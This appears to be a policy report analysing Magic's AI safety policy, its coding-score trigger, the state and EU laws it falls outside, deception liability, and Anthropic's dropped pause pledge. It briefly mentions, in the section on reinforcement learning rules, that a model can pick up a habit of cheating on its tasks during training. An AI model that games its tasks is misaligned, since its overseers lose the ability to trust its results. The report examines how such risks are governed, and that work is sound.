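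The sympathetic reading fits the evidence better for the period up to September. The trigger depends on a model's actual score, not on what it might have scored with better training, and there is no sign that the medium model ever passed the threshold. Magic may also have had an innocent reason for omitting LiveCodeBench, since the post is about pretraining and other researchers would have learned little about that from a two-year-old coding benchmark.

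The hostile reading becomes more persuasive with each month that Magic keeps training. V5 is good enough that Magic has an obvious reason to test it, and the test costs little to run. If Magic scales up reinforcement learning without either a score below 50% or completed evaluations, it will have broken the policy in substance, however it defines a training run.

Magic also can no longer rely on being far behind. METR's template for pre-frontier developers reserves its lighter measures for models "substantially behind the capabilities of cutting-edge AI models" or of any hazardous model. Magic says its base model beats every open-weight one, so it would have trouble claiming that exemption, although V5's mathematics score shows that the company hasn't caught up with the leaders.

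### The planned update

Magic mentions its policy once in the post, in the sixth and last footnote. The company plans to publish a new version but gives no date. The new version is meant to cover "deployment gates" (conditions a model must meet before release), "safety requirements during RL [reinforcement learning] training, and how we approach alignment research".

The update could be the fuller policy that Magic promised in 2024. Deployment gates would need tests, which could be the missing evaluations for cyberoffence, AI research, replication and biological weapons. If Magic published them before scaling up V5's training, it would have met the duty in good time.

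Rules for reinforcement learning would also fill a gap. Under the 2024 policy, Magic checks a model when a training run ends, but the model can pick up a dangerous skill, or a habit of cheating on its tasks, during the run. Magic could pause long runs at set points, test the model and continue only if the results were acceptable. Since the company intends to put most of its effort into this kind of training, such a rule would probably improve safety more than changing the coding threshold would.

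The footnote doesn't mention the threshold. Magic might reasonably want to raise it, since 50% no longer marks the frontier. But suppose V5 scored 60% in October and a new policy in December raised the threshold to 80%. Even if the change met the 2024 policy's conditions for raising the threshold, any substantial training between October and December would still have been a breach if the evaluations weren't ready.

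## Does any law hold Magic to the policy?

No AI safety law currently requires Magic to keep the promises in its policy. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to follow their own published safety policies. But Magic trains its models with too little computing power for these laws to apply, and it almost certainly earns too little as well. The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold, which Magic hasn't reached either. General US law against deceiving customers might cover a broken promise, but that is uncertain, especially while Magic has no product.

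### Laws that make companies keep their own promises

California passed the first of the state laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a safety policy, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws. The policy must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. If the developer breaks its own policy, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

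If this law applied to Magic, it would fill several gaps in the 2024 policy. Magic would have to review the policy every year. If it raised the 50% threshold, it would have to publish the change within 30 days and justify it. It would also have to describe how it manages the risks of using its models for its own research. Its voluntary promise to halt development would become enforceable.

The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. An awkward side effect is that it is much easier to prove a company broke a promise to halt in a clearly described situation than a promise to "consider appropriate measures." The fines are also small for this industry. A $1 million fine would cost Magic less than leaving its 2024 chips idle for three days.

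New York and Illinois largely copied California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same maximum and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

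The table gives each law's thresholds and V5's share of the compute threshold. The EU row describes the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold for the main duties | When the main duties start | V5's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year | January 2026 | 1.6% |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year | January 2027 | 1.6% |
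| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year | January 2028 | 1.6% |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | August 2025 | 16% |

### How far Magic is below the thresholds

V3 used more compute than V5, but only about 4% of the state threshold and 39% of the European one. All the main runs that Magic lists, from V2 to V5, add up to about 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds, and the laws count the compute behind each model, not a company's total.

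These totals are estimates that omit some of the compute used to process long texts. Magic says the omitted part is less than half of its models' compute, so the true totals should be less than double the published ones. That would not take any of its models over either threshold.

The state laws also have a revenue test of $500 million a year, which Magic could hardly have met without a product. The test counts the revenue of any company that controls Magic, so Magic could meet it immediately if a large technology company bought it. But V5 would still not make the buyer subject to the main duties, because a developer must also meet the compute test.

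California's legislators left companies like Magic out on purpose. They wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They added that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's is aimed at small developers.

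A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million has a few lighter duties in all three states. It must report serious safety incidents, must not mislead people about catastrophic risks, and must publish basic facts about a model when it releases one, such as its intended uses. But the fines apply only to large developers, so if Magic trained a model that large next year, it would face no fine under these laws for ignoring those duties.

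### Could more training take V5 over the line?

All three state laws count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward the threshold, along with the original training run, so a company can't stay below it by splitting its training into stages. This matters for Magic because it plans to scale up reinforcement learning on V5.

To pass 10²⁶ operations, Magic would have to train V5 further with about 60 times the compute used so far. At the price Magic gives for V5's largest run, that would probably cost at least $240 million, nearly half the money Magic says it has raised. To pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, Magic would need only about five times V5's original compute, which would cost roughly $21 million at the same price. A well-funded company could do that within a normal development cycle.

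The state laws can apply before a model is released. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use enough compute to qualify. A large developer's policy must also cover models it uses only internally. The laws are stricter about timing than Magic's trigger, which applies only at the end of a training run. By then, a company covered by California's law would already need a policy in force.

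The EU's AI Act mostly applies to companies that put a model on the European market, so Magic has few obligations under it until it does so. A developer that plans to sell there must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, even if it learns this during training. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Unless the Commission did so, the Act would mainly require documentation for a model like V5, not tests for dangerous capabilities.

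Developers of models above the EU threshold can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. METR quotes the Code's commitment to protect models against theft "along the entire model lifecycle". If Magic followed the Code, it would have to protect the model's weights during training, not only once the model seemed dangerous.

### What better training methods do to a compute threshold

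Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more computing power are more dangerous. This assumption is reasonable when developers use similar methods, but it is less reliable when one developer learns to train an equally good model with much less computing power.

Magic claims a 48-fold advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code. If that advantage held for V5's largest run, which used 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek would need about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train an equally good model. That is 78% of the state threshold and nearly eight times the European one.

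This is only an illustration, because nobody outside Magic has verified the claim it rests on. Magic also measured the 48-fold advantage at DeepSeek V4 Pro's level of performance, which its own method reached with about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The advantage could be larger or smaller at V5's full size. Magic says a model as capable as its largest V5 would cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's method and about $4 million with its own. At the same price per FLOP, that implies DeepSeek's method would need at least about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

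The answer also depends on what the model is predicting. With Magic's 21-fold advantage on mathematics papers, the DeepSeek equivalent would be 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the state threshold. With its 120-fold advantage on computer science papers, the equivalent would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the threshold. So a legislator couldn't fix the problem by multiplying each developer's compute by a single efficiency score, because the score changes with the kind of text being predicted.

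Efficiency gains within one company have the same effect. By Magic's figures, matching V5 with its late-2024 method would have taken more than 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over eight times the state threshold. A law with that threshold would have covered a model as capable as V5 in 2024 but would not cover it in 2026, although an attacker could do as much with it.

However, training runs are getting larger. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold will therefore cover many more models, including some no longer near the frontier, though it could still miss an unusually efficient model from a small company.

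### Would a capability trigger work better in law?

A capability trigger like Magic's avoids this problem because it measures what the model can do. If V5 scored 60% on LiveCodeBench, Magic would have to evaluate it whether it had cost $4 million or $400 million to train.

Legislators still have good reasons to prefer compute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

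Magic's trigger does badly on all three. Nobody knows a model's coding score before training it, the score depends on the test conditions, and outsiders can't check it without access to the model. A developer can plan its compute before training starts, and adding up compute is much simpler than measuring a coding score. But outsiders can't always check compute easily either, as V5 shows.

A law could combine a compute threshold with capability tests. Any developer that trained a model with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations would have to run a few cheap tests under fixed conditions, and would have to run the expensive evaluations only if the model did well. The tests would cover V5 but not a small chatbot. The main drawback is that more small companies would have to run and report tests. The main benefit is that regulators would no longer overlook a capable model because it was trained efficiently.

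Congress is not close to passing such a law. Keith reported in December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

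The bill could make it harder to cover Magic. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting obligations on "artificial intelligence developers". If courts read that phrase to include small developers, California might be unable to pass the further legislation it thought it might need. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now proposes to let stronger state laws stand, which would reduce this risk.

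### Can a broken promise count as deception?

A company can be liable for a promise it had no duty to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It generally has to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

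The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their published privacy promises. Facebook, for example, settled such a case in 2011. Like a privacy promise, a safety policy is a public statement about how a company will behave. But a privacy promise concerns the customer's own data, while Magic's policy mostly protects strangers from attacks and accidents, so it would be harder to show that the policy affected anybody's decision to buy.

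Legal action against Magic would also be difficult at present because the company has no product and therefore no customers to mislead. The policy's wording would also help Magic, since a court would find it much harder to decide whether its evaluations were "adequate" or its further development "substantial" than whether a company had sold somebody's data.

The case against Magic would be stronger if it used the policy to sell a product. Suppose Magic told a bank that it had tested its coding agent for dangerous hacking skills under the AGI Readiness Policy, when it had run no such test. That would be a false statement of fact that would probably matter to the bank. The bank might also have a claim for breach of contract if the contract included the policy. If Magic merely left the 2024 policy on its website and fell behind on the evaluations, a claim would be much weaker, though not hopeless.

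Investors might have a claim if they bought shares relying on a false statement about safety and then lost money. They would have to show that the statement mattered to their decision, which could be difficult when most of them were investing in the company's technology.

California's SB 53 removes much of this uncertainty for large frontier developers. It bans them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own policies, even if no customer relied on those statements. It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban doesn't cover Magic, but SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so the ordinary rules against deception still apply to the company.

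Even a successful deception case might not make Magic's models safer. It would penalise the false statement, and Magic could usually avoid further trouble by correcting or withdrawing the policy instead of running the tests. Outsiders would also need to learn of the breach first, probably from an employee, but the special whistleblower protections in California's law cover only safety staff at frontier developers. The Seoul commitments are also voluntary, so nobody can use them to enforce the policy.

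## Is a safety policy worth anything from a company without frontier models?

A safety policy from a company like Magic can be worth something because it can make the company start safety work earlier. It is a much weaker guarantee that the company will stop when stopping is expensive. The best evidence for both points comes from Anthropic. Its policy led it to build the safeguards it could, but in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause if it couldn't build the harder ones in time.

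### Why promise anything before there is a model to test?

A company can most easily set a fair threshold before it knows whether its own models will exceed it. When Magic chose 50% in 2024, its prototype didn't yet write code well. If Magic had waited for V5, its staff would have known roughly what V5 could do and had a good reason to pick a higher number.

People with very different expectations about AI can also agree on an early promise. Karnofsky (2024) argues this for conditional commitments in general in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can support the promise because it will soon bring in safeguards, and someone who thinks such models are decades away can support it because it will require little more than some testing. A worried engineer and a sceptical investor at Magic could both have agreed to the 50% rule while still disagreeing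 about AGI.

A promise also sets a deadline for the work. Karnofsky suggests that a company forecast when its models will reach the dangerous level, then plan its hiring backwards from that date. If Magic expected to pass 50% in nine months and needed six to build a decent hacking test, it would have to find the right people within three. Karnofsky cites Anthropic, which said its safety and security teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have safeguards ready in time.

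Once the promise is public, other people can cite it. An engineer who thinks the company is rushing can point to her employer's own policy, which is easier than defending her opinion against her boss's. Investors and journalists can ask what V5 scored on LiveCodeBench. Without a published threshold, Magic could dismiss that as a question about marketing.

Finally, a conditional promise spares a small company tests it doesn't need yet. METR places Magic among the companies that commit to intensive evaluations only after their models approach frontier performance. Waiting also helps because other people keep developing the tests. Karnofsky describes experiments in which a human expert plays a future AI model and advises novices over Slack. The transcripts show where the novices need the most help, and researchers can turn those moments into automated questions. A company that starts later may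 be able to use the questions without paying for the experiment.

Such promises from small companies also matter because dangerous models could become cheap enough for them to build. Karnofsky expects any given AI capability to get cheaper to produce, so that more companies can produce it. Magic says V5's largest run cost about $4 million. If a dangerous model ever costs that little, policies at three or four giant companies won't be enough.

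### What critics can say, and what Magic can answer

The most obvious objection is that Magic assesses its own compliance. Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company does more or less than it writes down. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

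The passages that METR quotes from Magic's policy still mention outside advisers but no auditor. Magic could answer that every young safety practice starts with self-assessment, which was a good answer in 2024. Karnofsky took the same view in September of that year, but he sketched a timeline on which outside audits would become more important within one or two years, and those two years are now over.

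Magic can also rewrite the terms. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. They don't establish why xAI removed the thresholds, but the timing looks bad. In Magic's defence, a policy that nobody could change would soon be useless, and 50% is already out of date as a measure of the frontier. Publishing a policy also lets critics detect changes to it, and they could catch xAI's only because the company had published its draft.

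A third complaint is that Magic has not written the expensive parts of its policy, so nobody there has had to approve a budget for them. Magic's best excuse, that early tests go out of date, no longer applies once the company has a capable model, and V5 is probably capable enough.

Magic earned praise from Jack Clark and a place in METR's comparisons about two years before it had a model likely to trigger any demanding duty. This publicity arguably took little effort, but a company that has accepted praise for a promise has more to lose by breaking it. Magic also at least published a policy. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI, still had not done so when Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve that had.

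The hardest objection is that by the time a model passes the threshold, the company has already spent the money, has something to sell and can see its rivals moving. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects that a company that made such a pledge just to look good will abandon it when keeping it would clearly restrict the company.

Magic's first duty is mild enough to meet under some of this pressure, because any halt ends once the evaluations are ready. The pressure would become severe later if an evaluation found a dangerous capability and Magic had no safeguard for it.

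Some developers relieve that pressure with an escape clause. In his 2024 paper, Karnofsky suggests letting a company drop its commitments if another company that doesn't follow them is close to building more capable models. This would make little sense for Magic, because a company behind the frontier always has rivals ahead of it, and just one that didn't follow the commitments would release Magic from them immediately. To Magic's credit, the passages that METR quotes contain no such clause.

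### What Anthropic's policy achieved

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Karnofsky's work with METR had helped shape the idea behind it. Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, for example, would need the ASL-3 safeguards, which covered misuse of the model and theft of its weights. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would restrict the model or pause training. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, much as Magic did with most of its safeguards.

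Anthropic (2026) credits its own safety policy with pushing the company to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, believes the company would not have made its models as hard to misuse for weapons without a policy very much like this one.

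By his account, blocking weapons advice reliably takes work from many departments. Engineers have to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked, or decide who deserves an exemption. Partners that offer the models on their own platforms have to run the same filters. Most of these people are busy with other work, and the blocking would fail if a few of them neglected it. Neglecting it became awkward because the company had publicly declared the goal and one officer was responsible for it.

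Even so, Karnofsky isn't sure the result justified the effort. He is more doubtful about security. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how much data could leave its systems. But employees disagreed about whether the standard was meant to stop sophisticated insiders, and he worries that the focus on model weights drew effort away from ordinary security work.

Anthropic wrote a public report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when somebody has proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues have often objected that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is a smaller effect, but it may be the easiest to copy.

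### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick biology tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

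Second, governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it had in mind for the higher levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers and which RAND calls "currently not possible". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds the argument that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies might take the lead.

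Karnofsky describes a further, more serious problem with conditional commitments. Anthropic's policy was meant to make the company look carefully for danger, but it also gave the company a strong reason not to find any. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a ruinous pause. Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

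Version 3.0 turns the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and will grade its own progress towards them. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. In February 2026 it said its current models didn't yet require that review.

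### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics thought the change went far beyond an update. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus, who was tied up so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The commenter objects that a company hasn't committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another says that people had made career decisions based on the pledge.

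Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision, and that Anthropic had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He asks exactly who promised what to whom. He also concedes that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding pledge, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Anthropic kept the right to change its policy, so changing it didn't violate the policy's terms. But if its employees told people that the pledge was binding, those people had good reason to rely on it, and their complaint is fair even though Anthropic had kept that right.

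The evidence that Anthropic's policy has helped is weaker than it may sound, because it comes from Anthropic and from Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision and is married to the company's president. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without a policy, either. Karnofsky's admission of pressure is more credible because it is embarrassing, although it also supports the change he wanted.

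With that caution, the case supports both sides of the argument. A fixed point did get work started when the goal was near, well defined and achievable, as ASL-3 was. Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared when Anthropic turned to ASL-4, because the goals were daunting and abstract. The critics were right that the demanding part of the promise was fragile, since Anthropic dropped it before reaching the threshold.

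The case also exposes a weakness in the argument that promises are easiest to make early on. They are easy partly because nobody has yet had to work out whether the company can keep them. Karnofsky had assumed that companies would push back against commitments they couldn't keep, but Anthropic spent more than two years with a policy whose later stages it had no realistic way of carrying out.

### How much of this carries over to Magic?

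Magic's first duty looks more like Anthropic's ASL-3 standard than its ASL-4 standard, because larger companies have already built evaluations for hacking, biology and AI research, and Magic could adapt their methods. This fits Karnofsky's conclusion that the best goals are "ambitious but achievable". Magic's promise to make its weights extremely difficult for governments to steal looks harder to keep. Anthropic has far more money and doubts that it could meet the most demanding version of that goal by itself.

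The threshold itself should cause less trouble, because once Magic has fixed the test conditions, a score of 54% is clearly above 50%. The next stage is more ambiguous. Magic would have to decide whether a model has reached one of its four loosely worded capability levels, and would face the same temptation as Anthropic to conclude that it hasn't.

Competition gives Magic a weaker excuse for breaking its promise than it gives Anthropic. Anthropic can argue that if it paused, a less careful company might lead the field. Magic doesn't lead the field, so a pause there would mostly hurt Magic. It might hurt a great deal, though, because Magic has no product. A company with customers would still have revenue during a six-month pause, but Magic would be spending its investors' money the whole time.

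Magic would probably gain less internally from its policy than Anthropic did from its own. The main benefit at Anthropic was getting many departments to cooperate. In a company with a few dozen employees, a chief executive who wants that cooperation can get it quickly without a policy. Magic's policy might help more by protecting time for safety work, which is easy to postpone when the same few engineers are also training the next model.

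Magic differs from Anthropic most in how closely outsiders follow its policy. When Anthropic changed its policy, it published its reasons, and critics criticized them in detail in long essays and comment threads. Karnofsky says these policies were never meant to rely on ironclad commitments, only on companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standard. Few people follow Magic's policy closely enough to embarrass it, so the company could let its promise lapse and draw criticism from only a handful of specialists.

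All of this rests on one large company's experience, and Magic's directors may simply care more, or less, about keeping their word.

### How independent graders scored Magic

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI gave Magic's policy 11%, which puts it tenth of twelve, ahead of Naver and Cohere. The last column of the table gives the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found on each criterion.

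| What they graded | Magic | Median | Highest company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 12% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 14% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 8% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 10% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 11% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its policy doesn't mention the subject, 25% for limited information and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Commitments that say "will" score higher than those that say "may". Two researchers first scored different subjects, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

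Magic comes closest to the median in analysing risks, presumably because its trigger is a measurable number. It falls furthest behind in treating risks, which covers safeguards and security, because it mostly postponed both. This is compatible with METR finding seven of nine elements in Magic's policy, since the policy mentions most of the right subjects but says little about each.

Magic's 11% needs careful reading because Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written policies rather than their practices, and they say their method can't detect a threshold set too high. They took their standard from industries with decades of practice, so even the best company scored only 34%. They applied the same criteria to every company, so Magic lost points for missing safeguards that its 2024 models didn't need. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Scoring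 involves judgement, so the one-point gap between Magic and Naver means very little.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counts Magic among only four companies that had published a safety policy by then. It proposes criteria for grading such policies but, as Stelling and colleagues note, doesn't apply them.

The governance row is the most useful one for Magic, where it scores 10% and the combined best practices reach 75%. Many of those practices require appointing people and writing rules rather than solving research problems, so a small company could copy them.

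### Four changes that would give the policy force

Magic could start by publishing a coding score for every large training run, whether or not it releases the model. METR's template for pre-frontier developers requires public scores only when a model is released, so it wouldn't require one for V5. For each run, Magic would need to give only the score and the test conditions. If Magic worried that exact scores would help its competitors, it could publish a range, such as "below 40%", "40% to 50%" or "above 50%". It has already disclosed how well V5 predicts text, so a range would reveal little more.

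A published score is only useful if it is true, so Magic should also name an outside checker. It has previously asked Fireworks to confirm its measurements of other companies' models. This checker would test Magic's own model, after enough extra training to bring out its coding skill, and confirm that the list included every large training run.

The checker should also judge whether the dangerous-capability evaluations are adequate. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company shouldn't make that judgement alone when a pause depends on the answer. Anthropic's rules for its own outside reviewers are a reasonable model. Reviewers must know the field, have no major conflict of interest and see the report with few or no redactions. A checker that Magic pays might still be lenient, but Magic could reduce that risk by promising in advance to publish the checker's conclusion.

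The third change is a deadline for the fuller policy. Magic has promised to publish its full safeguards by the time it finishes implementing the policy, so the promise can't be overdue until implementation is finished. It could instead commit to publishing by a set date or the start of its next large training run, whichever comes first. Six companies never published their policies despite the due date in the Seoul commitments, so a deadline doesn't guarantee publication, but it does let everyone see when a company has missed it.

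Finally, Magic should give notice before weakening its policy. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, the company promised to publish changes before they took effect and log them, but it set no minimum notice period. Sixty days would give Magic's staff, investors and critics time to object while the old terms still applied. Models that Magic had already trained should stay under those terms; otherwise, the company could see a model's score and then move the threshold. Changes that made the policy stricter could take effect immediately.

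Anthropic might have dropped its pledge to pause even with advance notice, since it had thought about the change for about a year and had reasons for it. But notice would have given the people relying on the pledge a chance to argue before the decision was final.
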